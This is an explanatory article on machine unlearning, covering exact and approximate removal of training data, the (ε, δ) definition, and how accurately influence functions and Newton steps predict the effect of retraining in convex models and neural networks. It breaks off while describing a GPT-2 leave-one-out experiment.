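# Removing the influence of training data by editing a network's weights, and whether influence estimates can certify the removal

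## What it means to remove an example from a trained network

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though certain examples had never been in its training data. The sure way to do this is to delete the examples and retrain from scratch, but for a large model that can take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to edit the existing model instead. Some methods compute a correction to the weights, some train the model a little further, and some shrink or delete the weights that seem most tied to the unwanted examples. A smaller body of work tries to prove that such an edit succeeded, though it is not obvious what should count as success.

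### Training, and what an example leaves behind

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training searches for weights that keep a measure of error, the loss, small on average over the training examples. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss on one example $z$. With $n$ examples, training tries to minimise

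$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

The algorithm starts from random weights. It draws a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then does the same with another batch.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It describes the loss's curvature, or how its slopes change as the weights move. Near the end of training, moving the weights in a direction of high curvature changes the loss more than moving them the same distance in a flat direction. The gradients of the individual examples also roughly cancel at that point, but they no longer do once an example is removed. Influence functions use the Hessian to estimate how far the weights would have to move for the remaining gradients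 to cancel again, and so how leaving the example out would affect the network.

Removing an example from a trained network is different from deleting a row from a database. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each training update depends on all the updates before it, so an example from an early batch indirectly affects every later step.

The forget set consists of the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same recipe as the original model. It is the standard for judging whether removal succeeded. Unlearning is any procedure that changes the existing model to resemble a retrained one, using less computation than retraining.

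The oldest motive for removing training data is privacy law. In the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". Machine-learning researchers often take the article to cover trained models as well as stored records, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, say that reading is still open to debate. According to a law firm's summary, CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board considers that authorities might order a developer who broke the rules while building a model to erase the dataset or retrain the model. Copyright is another motive, and AI firms now claim that they can take music out of a model after training, as Houghton (2026) reports in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*.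 Developers may also want to remove malicious examples that somebody planted in the data, or a paper on designing novel viruses that was included by mistake.

### Three goals that come apart

These motives call for different kinds of removal. On the usual reading, the right to erasure requires a developer to match the model they would have got by retraining without the person's data. A developer worried about virus design wants to make the information impossible to recover by prompting, further training or inspecting the weights. A developer with poisoned data may only need to change one behaviour. Bourtoule and colleagues, who aim to match the retrained model, remark that their guarantee is far stricter than poisoning requires.

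A method can achieve one of these goals and miss the others. An output filter that blocks certain answers changes behaviour but leaves the weights unchanged. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers makes the information unrecoverable, but the result does not resemble a retrained model. Information may also remain recoverable even when accuracy on the forgotten material is low. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that models edited by an influence-based update or by gradient ascent differed markedly from retrained ones when an attacker tried to recover the lost knowledge through small changes to the weights.

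Accuracy on the forget set also misleads because a model that has forgotten an image can still classify it correctly. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove this for random deletion in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one source, and someone picks the forget set at random. For a model trained only on the retain set, the forgotten examples are then fresh draws from the same source. Its expected accuracy on them equals its expected accuracy on new data, which is high for a good classifier.

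In their experiment, they removed 5,000 random training images (the forget set) from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained a mid-sized image classifier on the rest. Averaged over three runs, the retrained models correctly labelled 94.75% of the forget set, 94.35% of the test images and 100% of the retained images. Gradient ascent, a crude method that raises the loss on the forget set, reduced accuracy on that set to 20.02%, but it damaged the whole classifier, reducing accuracy on the retained and test images to about 20% as well. Continuing to train on the retained images alone had too little effect. Accuracy on the forget set remained at 99.74%, five points above the retrained models, which suggests that those images still influenced the network.

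The target in this experiment is therefore about 95%, and a method can fail by scoring above or below it. Matching the target is not enough, because two models can get the same share of images right but differ in which ones they get right and how confidently. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, analysed a public competition in which entrants had to remove some users' photographs from a network that predicts age from faces. The retrained models scored 85.6% on the forget set. Several unlearning methods came similarly close to that figure but scored very differently on a finer comparison with the retrained models. The target also depends on the forget set. If someone deletes every picture of one class, the target accuracy is near zero, because the retrained model has never been trained on that label and gets those pictures wrong.

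Retraining a model without an example does not guarantee that the example's information disappears. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could complete exactly when given the first 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights yielded 151,598 such passages. When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, the new models still completed as many as 40% of them.

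For every surviving passage that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found near-duplicates in the training data that the deletion had missed. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a listed passage, the share of passages that survived fell to about 1%, and much of what remained followed predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with 1,000 memorised sequences and a different model of about a billion weights, and a significant fraction again survived.

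Retraining in these experiments removed all influence of the named sequences. The model still produced the text because the retain set also contained it, or near copies of it. A fact about a person that appears on twenty web pages will survive the removal of one of them. Bogen and colleagues extend this point to information that no retained document contains. A model may produce a deleted phone number because it has learned how phone numbers look, or may infer something about one person's health from the records of similar people and details in the prompt. Someone who wants to prevent such output has to decide how much to include in the forget set, and Bogen and colleagues see no obvious rule for deciding. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman that the developer can find may still leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, but removing everything about spiders,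 comic books and the colours red and blue takes out far more than intended.

### One recipe, many retrained models

Two training runs on identical data end with different weights, because the starting weights and batch order are random, and on parallel hardware even processor timing can matter. The proper reference for an unlearned model is therefore the distribution of models that the training recipe might produce from the retain set. A single retrained model isn't enough, because an unlearned model that differs from it may be no further from it than another retrained model would be.

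Comparing distributions takes many models. For the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues ran each unlearning algorithm 512 times and compared the outputs, example by example, with those of 512 retrained models. They admit this is awkward, because a method meant to save computation defeats its purpose if checking it takes far more computation than retraining would, unless there are good grounds to expect the same performance on the next forget set.

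*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce practically the same weights. Whether a developer has unlearned an example therefore depends on the procedure used, and can't be determined from the weights alone.

### Exact unlearning has to start before training

Unlearning is exact when unlearned models have the same distribution as retrained ones. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) gave an early version of this definition and noted that it can be relaxed to require only that the distance between the two distributions stay below a bound. The relaxed version, approximate unlearning, covers nearly every method that edits weights after training, including weight surgery, which changes, shrinks or deletes chosen weights with little or no further training.

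The best-known exact alternative is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. Each shard's data is added in slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model's weights before adding each new slice. The system answers a query by combining the models' votes. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last copy saved before the example was added, so nothing in the final system has ever depended on that example.

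With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, the best possible speed-up for one request is $(R+1)S/2$, or 510 for the 20 shards and 50 slices tested. The measured speed-ups were much smaller, because multiple requests affect several shards and most examples are not in the last slice. Eight requests on a dataset of shopping records gave a speed-up of 4.63, and 18 requests on images of house numbers gave 2.45, both with accuracy losses of less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, 39 requests gave a speed-up of only 1.36, and top-five accuracy (how often the true label was among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points, because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a network already trained on other data greatly reduced that loss.

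*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA is guaranteed to be exact only when deletion requests do not depend on the published model. If people ask for deletion because of what the model revealed about them, the scheme needs to be modified. A more basic limit is that the developer must choose SISA before training begins. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 405B, a large language model from Meta, which nobody can now make compatible with a method of this kind. For existing models, the choice is between full retraining and an approximation.

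### How close is close enough: the (ε, δ) definition

The standard way to state the quality of an approximation borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then $A(D \setminus F)$ is a retrained model and $U(A(D), F, D)$ an unlearned one. The procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $W$ of possible weight settings,

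$$\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in W] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), F, D) \in W] + \delta.$$

This means that any property of the finished weights has nearly the same probability after unlearning as after retraining. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance for rare failures. In exact unlearning, both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero.

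Let $W$ be the set of weight settings with which the model completes a certain phone number, and suppose that retraining produces such weights 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, unlearning may produce them at most about 2.7% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 1.1%.

We can also read $\varepsilon$ as the difficulty of a guessing game. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to hand over a retrained or an unlearned model, and the guesser must say which it is. If $\delta$ is negligible, the guesser is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 50% at $\varepsilon = 0$, 52.5% at 0.1, 73% at 1 and 95% at 3. These limits hold regardless of computing power and follow from a theorem that Triantafillou and colleagues adapt from differential privacy. A proof with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is therefore a strong guarantee,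 but one with $\varepsilon = 3$ still allows a test that is nearly always right.

A small $\varepsilon$ also limits recovery of the removed data, since no attack on the unlearned model can succeed much more often than the same attack on a retrained one. It doesn't protect information that an attacker can extract from the retrained model, so the phone number on twenty web pages stays recoverable however small $\varepsilon$ is.

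Bourtoule and colleagues object to any bound above zero because they think a forgotten example should contribute nothing. That is a fair reading of "right to erasure". But a developer who did not plan for exact removal can offer it only by retraining, and at a small enough $\varepsilon$ no test could reliably detect the remaining difference. The more serious problem is that for most approximate methods nobody knows $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Researchers in certified unlearning prove values for them, usually by adding calibrated random noise to the weights.

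Certificates also differ in what they compare. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, compare two versions. One measures the unlearned model against retraining, as in the formulas above. This requires random training, because deterministic training yields a single retrained model, which an unlearning procedure that adds continuous noise will almost never reproduce exactly. The other version compares two outcomes of the same procedure. In one case, the network is trained on everything and then unlearns the forget set. In the other, it is trained on the retain set and then goes through the same unlearning step with nothing to forget. This version works for deterministic training and ensures that the outcome hardly depends on the forgotten data, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome resembles a retrained model. For example,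 a procedure that discarded the network and always returned the same fixed weights would pass with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$.

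## Estimating the effect of leaving examples out

An example's leave-one-out effect is the change in a model, or in one of its outputs, when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring this effect for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate it from the existing model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how far one observation can shift an estimate, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into wide use in machine learning. Influence functions are a form of data attribution, which predicts how a model's outputs would change if its training data changed.

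### Two formulas for the shift in the weights

Calculus needs a quantity that changes gradually, so the derivation gives the example $z$ an adjustable extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the loss (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of the unlearning definition):

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta; z).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model, $\hat\theta$. Since $L$ includes the loss on $z$ with weight $1/n$, setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels that term and leaves only the losses on the retained examples.

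The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla L(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta(\varepsilon); z) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z),$$

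where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $\hat\theta$. This derivative is the influence function. It gives the rate at which the weights move as the example starts to count for more. If the rate stayed constant all the way to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, removing the example would shift the weights by

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z).$$

For a forget set of several examples, the estimated shifts simply add up.

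The Newton step starts from the retained loss, $L(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}\ell(\theta; z)$. Newton's method replaces a loss with a quadratic bowl that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights, and jumps to the bottom of the bowl. The jump is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. At $\hat\theta$ the full gradient is zero, so the gradient of the retained loss is $-\frac{1}{n}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z)$, and the step is

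$$\frac{1}{n}\left[H - \frac{1}{n}\nabla^2\ell(\hat\theta; z)\right]^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z).$$

The influence function and the Newton step differ only in the Hessian they use. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full training loss, which still includes the example being removed. The Newton step subtracts that example's contribution first, which makes it more accurate but requires a new inverse for every forget set. The influence function can reuse the same inverse each time.

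### A worked example: the mean of five numbers

If a model with a single weight $\theta$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ for each number $z$, the best weight is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2.5, so the true shift in the weight is −1.5.

At $\theta = 4$, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. Every example has second derivative 1, so $H = 1$. The influence function predicts that $\theta$ will change by $\frac{1}{5} \times (-6) = -1.2$. For the Newton step, the retained curvature is $1 - \frac{1}{5} = 0.8$, so the predicted change is $-1.2 / 0.8 = -1.5$, which is exact. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the Newton step gives the correct new weights for any quadratic loss, such as this one.

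The influence function underestimates the effect of removing the 10 because it extrapolates from the slope at full weight. If the 10 has weight $w$, from 1 (present) to 0 (gone), the weighted mean is $(10 + 10w)/(4 + w)$. Its slope is 1.2 at $w = 1$ and rises to 1.875 at $w = 0$, because the 10 makes up less and less of the total.

The shortfall depends on the example's leverage, $h$, which in this model is the share of the total curvature that the example supplies. The influence function gives $1 - h$ times the true shift. Here $h = 0.2$, so dividing 1.2 by 0.8 recovers the true shift of 1.5. The shortfall grows when the forget set contains near-duplicates. For linear two-class models, Koh, Ang and colleagues show that when $m$ identical copies of an example are removed together, the Newton step changes a prediction by the influence estimate divided by $1 - mh$. With $h = 0.2$ and four copies,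 the influence estimate is only a fifth of the Newton step's change.

### Why this is not gradient ascent

Both formulas use the forgotten example's gradient to move the weights, so they resemble gradient ascent on that example's loss, but the inverse Hessian changes the direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the forgotten example's gradient is the same for both. Gradient ascent moves the two weights equally. The influence function moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, because changing the first would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

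The formulas also determine how far to change the weights. In the example of the mean, gradient ascent on the 10 lowers $\theta$ past 2.5 and keeps lowering it, because the loss on the 10 has no upper limit.

Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the influence estimate for a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image of a 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a particular test 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the 7s were actually harmful.

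### From weights to outputs

Let $f(\theta)$ be some output of interest, such as the loss on a test image. The predicted change in it has three factors:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(\hat\theta; z).$$

In the formula, read from right to left, the example's gradient measures its pull on the weights, which disappears when the example is removed. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns the missing pull into a shift in the weights, and multiplying by the gradient of $f$ turns that shift into a change in the output.

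The last factor adds a second straight-line approximation, which can be worse than the first. Let $f$ be the loss of the five-number model on a new value, 3. At $\theta = 4$ this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 1.2, to an impossible negative loss. The true fall is 0.375. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by correcting the shift for leverage and then computing the loss itself at the shifted weights. This gives the exact answer in the five-number example.

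To find which examples influenced one output, researchers multiply the first two factors once, then combine the result with each training gradient. Unlearning instead uses the inverse Hessian times the summed gradient of the forget set, which gives a shift for every weight. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate to update the model. The same method can also move weight in the training loss from an original example to a corrected copy, for instance to replace a credit card number in an email without deleting the email.

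### What the derivation assumes

The influence function assumes, first, that training reached a minimum of the loss. If training stopped early, the gradient over the full training set is not zero, and a Newton step on the loss for the retained examples would partly continue the training. Second, it assumes that the Hessian has an inverse. If the loss is flat in some direction, there is no inverse and no unique minimum. Even when there is an inverse, the formula can point towards a higher loss if the curvature is negative in some direction. Third, it assumes that removal changes the model only slightly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, and influence estimates for them are often inaccurate.

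The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the estimated shift shrinks by about 1% in a direction of curvature 1, but by about 91% in a direction of curvature 0.001. Many implementations also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and so never has negative curvature. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the result approximates adjusting the current model to the changed data, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs, rather than retraining from scratch.

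### Approximating the inverse Hessian

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so nobody computes its inverse directly. The available shortcuts have different drawbacks.

LiSSA, an iterative method, never stores the Hessian. To find $H^{-1}v$ for some vector $v$, it starts with $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1},$$

after scaling the loss so that no curvature exceeds 1. With a single weight, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. Each round needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which costs about as much as a gradient. To save more time, LiSSA estimates the curvature in each round from one example or a small batch. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that this makes it identical to stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic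 problem.

LiSSA's estimates are noisy, and they converge slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For example, with $H = 0.01$ the correct answer is 100, but LiSSA has reached only 64 after a hundred rounds. Koh and Liang got accurate estimates for a logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits by averaging ten runs of 5,000 rounds each. Every new vector needs a new set of runs.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds a simplified Hessian that is easy to invert. It ignores curvature that links different layers and assumes that, within a layer, the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. The layer's curvature then factors into two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC inverts two matrices with a million entries each instead of one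 with a trillion. The inversion happens once, and later queries reuse the result.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the principal directions of K-FAC's simplified Hessian but re-estimates the curvature along each one from actual gradients. It still ignores interactions between layers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights and found it about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. That work covered only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. On a small language model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that this restriction lowered a score for the quality of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523. The eigenvalue correction may matter less, since Sindlinger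 and colleagues saw no clear improvement over plain K-FAC.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the model as well as the Hessian. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their final values, which turns the problem into a logistic regression with each example's gradient as its input. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to far fewer numbers, then applies a simplified version of the Newton formula for logistic regression. This version omits the leverage correction because it made little difference in Park and colleagues' tests. To even out the randomness of training, TRAK averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, which requires extra training. The scores predict changes in outputs but don't provide a new set of weights.

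Random compression approximately preserves how similar two gradients are, but that doesn't guarantee it preserves influence, because the influence formula also involves the inverse of the curvature matrix. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) proves that, without damping, compression preserves influence exactly only if it keeps at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has independent directions. With damping, the number of dimensions needed for a good approximation depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions whose curvature is large compared with $\lambda$.

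### How large the errors are in convex models

In convex models such as logistic regression, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Researchers can therefore train close to a global minimum, compute the inverse Hessian accurately and measure the errors of the formulas themselves.

Koh, Ang and colleagues compared predicted and actual effects on five datasets. For each dataset, they removed 1,700 groups of examples, one group at a time, and retrained the model. The groups contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The influence function ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. It usually underestimated the size of the effects, while the Newton step was much closer. Underestimation isn't guaranteed, though, and on artificial data they found groups for which the two formulas gave changes in opposite directions.

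The influence function's error grows as the number of weights approaches the number of examples. In logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of weights. With 100 weights and a million examples, the average leverage is 0.0001 and the correction hardly matters. With half as many weights as examples, the average leverage is 0.5 and the influence function typically underestimates the effect of leaving an example out by about half.

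Zou and colleagues prove a general version for regularised convex models with random Gaussian inputs. As the numbers of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio, the influence function's estimate approaches $1 - h$ times the true effect, where $h$ is the example's leverage. They tested this on simulated logistic regressions with twice as many weights as examples. Under weak regularisation the average leverage was about 0.69, so the estimate was typically less than a third of the true effect. The influence function also ranked the examples less accurately, because leverage varies between them. Its ranking had an agreement of 0.88 with the true one, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 or 1.00 for their corrected version. Under strong regularisation both rankings were perfect.

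Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose dividing each example's influence by $1 - h$ and adding up the results. For logistic regression this needs no further matrix inversion. They tested the method by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from five image, text and audio datasets. The rescaled predictions closely matched the effect of retraining, while the ordinary ones usually underestimated it.

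Adding up the corrections for individual examples still misses the curvature that the examples remove jointly. In the five-number example, removing the 4 alone doesn't change the mean and removing the 10 alone lowers it by 1.5, but removing both lowers it by 2.

Earlier theory could not explain why the Newton step did so much better. Its error bounds were valid only if the loss curved upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Logistic regression does not meet this condition, because the curvature approaches zero as the weights grow. Adding regularisation guarantees a minimum curvature, but in practice it is so small that the bounds become useless. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, calculate that for a typical logistic regression the old bound grows with the dataset, although the actual error shrinks.

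Their own proof needs enough curvature only in a small region around the point where the Newton step lands. If the Hessian changes little along the step, the gradient at that point is small. If the loss also curves upwards enough nearby, a small gradient means the true minimum is close.

They then work out the error for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, $n$ examples, $d$ weights and $k$ examples removed at random. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average errors are

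$$\text{Newton step versus retraining: } \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{influence function versus Newton step: } \frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}.$$

With a million training examples ($n$), 100 weights ($d$) and one removal ($k$), the true shift in the weights is of order $\sqrt{kd}/n$. The influence function's estimate of that shift is off by roughly one part in 10,000, and the Newton step's by one part in 100,000. If an adversary picks the forget set to make the errors as large as possible, the Newton step remains more accurate only while $k$ is well below $d$.

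Tighter bounds are useful for certified unlearning because they reduce the noise needed to hide the remaining error. These rates hold only when $k$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt{n}$, so with a million examples they apply only to models with far fewer than 1,000 weights.

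## How well influence estimates predict retraining in neural networks

Influence estimates can completely fail to predict the effect of retraining a neural network, because retraining may lead to a different minimum of the loss. In convex models, the estimates mostly get the size of the effect wrong, and correcting for leverage removes much of that error.

### Why the assumptions fail in networks

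A network often has more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. Consider a model with two weights, both starting at 0, and two training examples with losses $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2$. Training moves both weights to 1. If we drop the second example and retrain from the start, $\theta_2$ stays at 0. But the second example's gradient is zero at the trained weights, so the influence function predicts that dropping it changes nothing. Training the existing model further on the first example also changes nothing, because the model already fits that example perfectly.

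Influence functions also assume that training reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier to save computation or avoid overfitting. In deep networks, the curvature of the loss can be very large, which makes extrapolating from the current weights less reliable.

### Two older findings

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the effect of deleting an example and training the existing network further. They first used measurements of iris flowers and a network small enough that they could compute the inverse Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation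 from 0.82 to 0.56.

Results on larger networks depended on the architecture, the dataset and the test image. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper image classifier. Even in the small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

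On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more passes through the data without deleting anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one photograph would be hard to detect among changes of that size, so the low correlations partly reflect poor measurement.

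Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the mismatch. They turned retraining into an influence estimate in five steps and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each:

1. Start from the existing weights instead of the original random ones.
2. Penalise distance from the existing weights, which is what damping amounts to.
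3. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's current outputs, so that unfinished training does not resume.
4. Replace the network with its straight-line approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, for example with LiSSA.

The first three steps caused most of the mismatch in every network they tried. Together these steps define what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response. If training stopped at weights $\theta_s$, the response to removing example $z$ is

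$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(\theta; z) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta_s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $D_i$ measures how far the network's output on training example $i$ has moved from its output at $\theta_s$. For the usual losses, minimizing $D_i$ has the same effect as training on the model's predictions at $\theta_s$ instead of the true labels. Without the middle term, the best weights would be $\theta_s$ itself. The middle term favors weights that give a higher loss on $z$. The last term, with damping constant $\lambda$, keeps the weights close to $\theta_s$.

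Fitting a single value to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with squared error and no damping, shows how the response can differ from retraining. Here $D_i$ is half the squared change in the output. If training finished at the mean, 4, removing the 10 gives a response of 2.5, the same as retraining. If training stopped early at 3.5, the response is 1.875, while training to completion on the retained numbers still gives 2.5, because the response leaves out the progress that further training would have made.

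Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three possible targets. These are the rank correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Further training from existing weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
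| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The retraining figures are rough because they come from only 20 removals, but they show no sign that the influence estimates usefully predict retraining. The proximal response is often good enough for finding mislabelled or influential examples, as Bae and colleagues argue. It is a poorer target for unlearning because it keeps the outputs close to the current model's, including those that the forget set helped to shape.

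The two studies have conflicting findings about network size. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation improved as networks got wider, and saw no strong relationship with depth.

### Random seeds hide the effect of one example

The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the batch order, also changes the model, so measuring the effect of one example requires averaging over enough runs to cancel the differences between seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the noise from retraining often exceeds the effect of removing a single example, and its own accuracy scores fell sharply when the tests removed only one.

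For this reason, most tests remove many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs for a test query. The average of these correlations over queries is the linear datamodeling score.

Seed noise affects this score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the variance between seeds with the variance that the choice of subset causes. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for a model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. If $v$ is this ratio and the researcher averages $R$ runs per subset, then

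$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + v/R}} .$$

For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, even a perfect prediction of the average output would correlate at only about 0.48 with the outputs measured from one retraining run per subset. The limit rises to 0.77 with five runs, a common choice, and to 0.92 with twenty. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise between runs from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. On their three tasks, this reproduced the standard five-run score with between a half and a fifth as many retrainings.

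The effect of removing a single example is far harder to measure. Suppose that removing 1,000 random examples changes an output about as much as changing the seed does. If the effects of individual examples are independent and add up, one example causes a thousandth of that variance. A perfect prediction would then correlate at about 0.03 with single runs, and reaching 0.9 would require averaging more than 4,000 runs per example.

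Averaging over training runs can also hide real effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training example in a small regression task whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. An unlearning method should also reproduce such changes in variation.

### A leave-one-out test on GPT-2

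In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test with enough seeds to average out much of the noise. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text, and picked 50 of the sequences at random before computing any influence scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 more that each left out one of the picked sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs.

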